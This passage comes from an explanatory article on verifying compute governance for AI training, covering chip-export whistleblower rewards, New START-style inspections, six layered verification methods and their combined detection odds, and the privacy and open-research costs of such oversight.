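A House committee had approved that version 43 to 1 in April (FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate's bill then went to the House, where the last recorded action was to hold it at the desk (wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

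The programme would reward only reports of illegal exports, so someone who knew about an undeclared training run on legally bought chips could not claim a reward. A government could extend the rewards to cover undeclared training, but it would first need a rule against such runs. There may also be fewer potential witnesses in future, since Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the engineering work.

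### Short-notice inspections

Inspectors can learn things that no image shows, such as which chips are in a building and what they are running. The usual model is nuclear arms control. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Baker and colleagues note that host-country representatives have always accompanied the inspectors in such inspections, which helps protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The precedent also shows that inspections can lapse, since New START's stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

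Eighteen visits a year would cover large data centres fairly well. If inspectors chose at random from the 86 sites that Epoch AI was tracking in September, each site would have about a one in five chance of a visit in any year. Pluralis-8B was trained on 330 contributor machines. If each had been in a different place, each would have had about a one in 18 chance of a visit in any year, and the training run lasted less than six weeks. Inspectors would also need to know where the machines were.

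Rehman, who claims no expertise, points out that the Chip Security Act refers to "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. Nuclear inspectors rely on surprise, and audits on a known schedule would give much weaker assurance.

### How the layers combine

No single tool can do everything an overseer needs. Baker and colleagues divide the work into four tasks for inspectors: confirming that a developer has described its computing accurately, that the models and data it declared comply with the rules, that it is not doing other large-scale work in its known data centres, and that it has no large undeclared group of chips.

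They propose six layers, each of which could in principle complete all four tasks.

| Layer | What it examines | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The most thorough version needs redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and similar signs | Measurements give only approximate totals |
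| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Staff may not come forward |
| Interviews | Answers to an agreed set of questions | Interviewers may not recognise a false answer |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements to the six, partly because dispersed training makes both less reliable.

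A scheme is only about as good as its weakest task. If it detected 90% of violations in three of the tasks but only 30% of undeclared groups of chips, most developers with undeclared chips would go unnoticed. Extra layers help. Two independent layers that each had a 30% chance of finding the chips would together have a 51% chance, and six would have an 88% chance.

Those percentages are invented for illustration, and the layers would not be fully independent. Three of them rely on people, so a project with a very small staff would weaken all three. Baker and colleagues based their analysis on published research and 18 expert interviews, and nobody has tried the six layers together. They consider the three that rely on people closest to ready. The technical layers need years of work, which has had little funding. Research on one leading design for chip-monitoring devices received $4.1 million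 in 2024.

The scheme is also meant only for thousands of advanced chips running for months under one organisation's control, whether or not they are in one place. That description fits multi-site training by a large company but none of the four main internet pre-training runs, which used far fewer chips, in most cases belonging to many owners. If thousands of consumer devices could train a dangerous model, Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers would no longer work and overseers would have to depend on people.

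### Costs to privacy, open research and ordinary users

Heim and colleagues, who support compute governance, warn that intrusive versions of it could infringe on civil liberties and strengthen authoritarian governments. Every additional person with access to a provider's records also makes a leak more likely. Heim and colleagues would therefore check only customers who buy large amounts of AI computing directly, using records that providers already keep. This would exempt almost everyone who uses a chatbot or rents a few chips. Some companies that would still be checked fear for their trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues want inspectors to learn little more than whether a developer had complied.

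Nvidia fears that location checks will make foreign customers distrust its chips, and those customers might then turn to Huawei. Chinese officials have questioned whether the chips are secure. Supporters reply that a delay check reveals a region, not an address, and does not expose the customer's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* also says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the sentence it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them. A foreign buyer might reasonably want the law itself to forbid them.

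Critics also doubt that the checks are practical. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work on a large scale because chips sit inside servers, often in complicated and opaque facilities. This objection is stronger against continuous tracking than against occasional checks that a chip is in roughly the right country. The bill as introduced also covered only high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories (CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*).

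Open research would suffer most from rules aimed at small runs. Kryś and colleagues point out that dispersed training could let people contribute private data, such as records from their cars, without handing it to a central company. A threshold of several thousand chips would not affect university experiments or any of the main internet pre-training runs.

Lowering the threshold far enough to catch those runs would extend the burden of oversight to people and organizations with much less computing power. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, with its limit of 16 H100s, would require inspections of university clusters and small companies. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that checking small amounts of computing could intrude on consumer hardware and would need more precise methods than anyone has now. That is a heavy burden to impose for monitoring internet runs while they remain so far behind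 the frontier.
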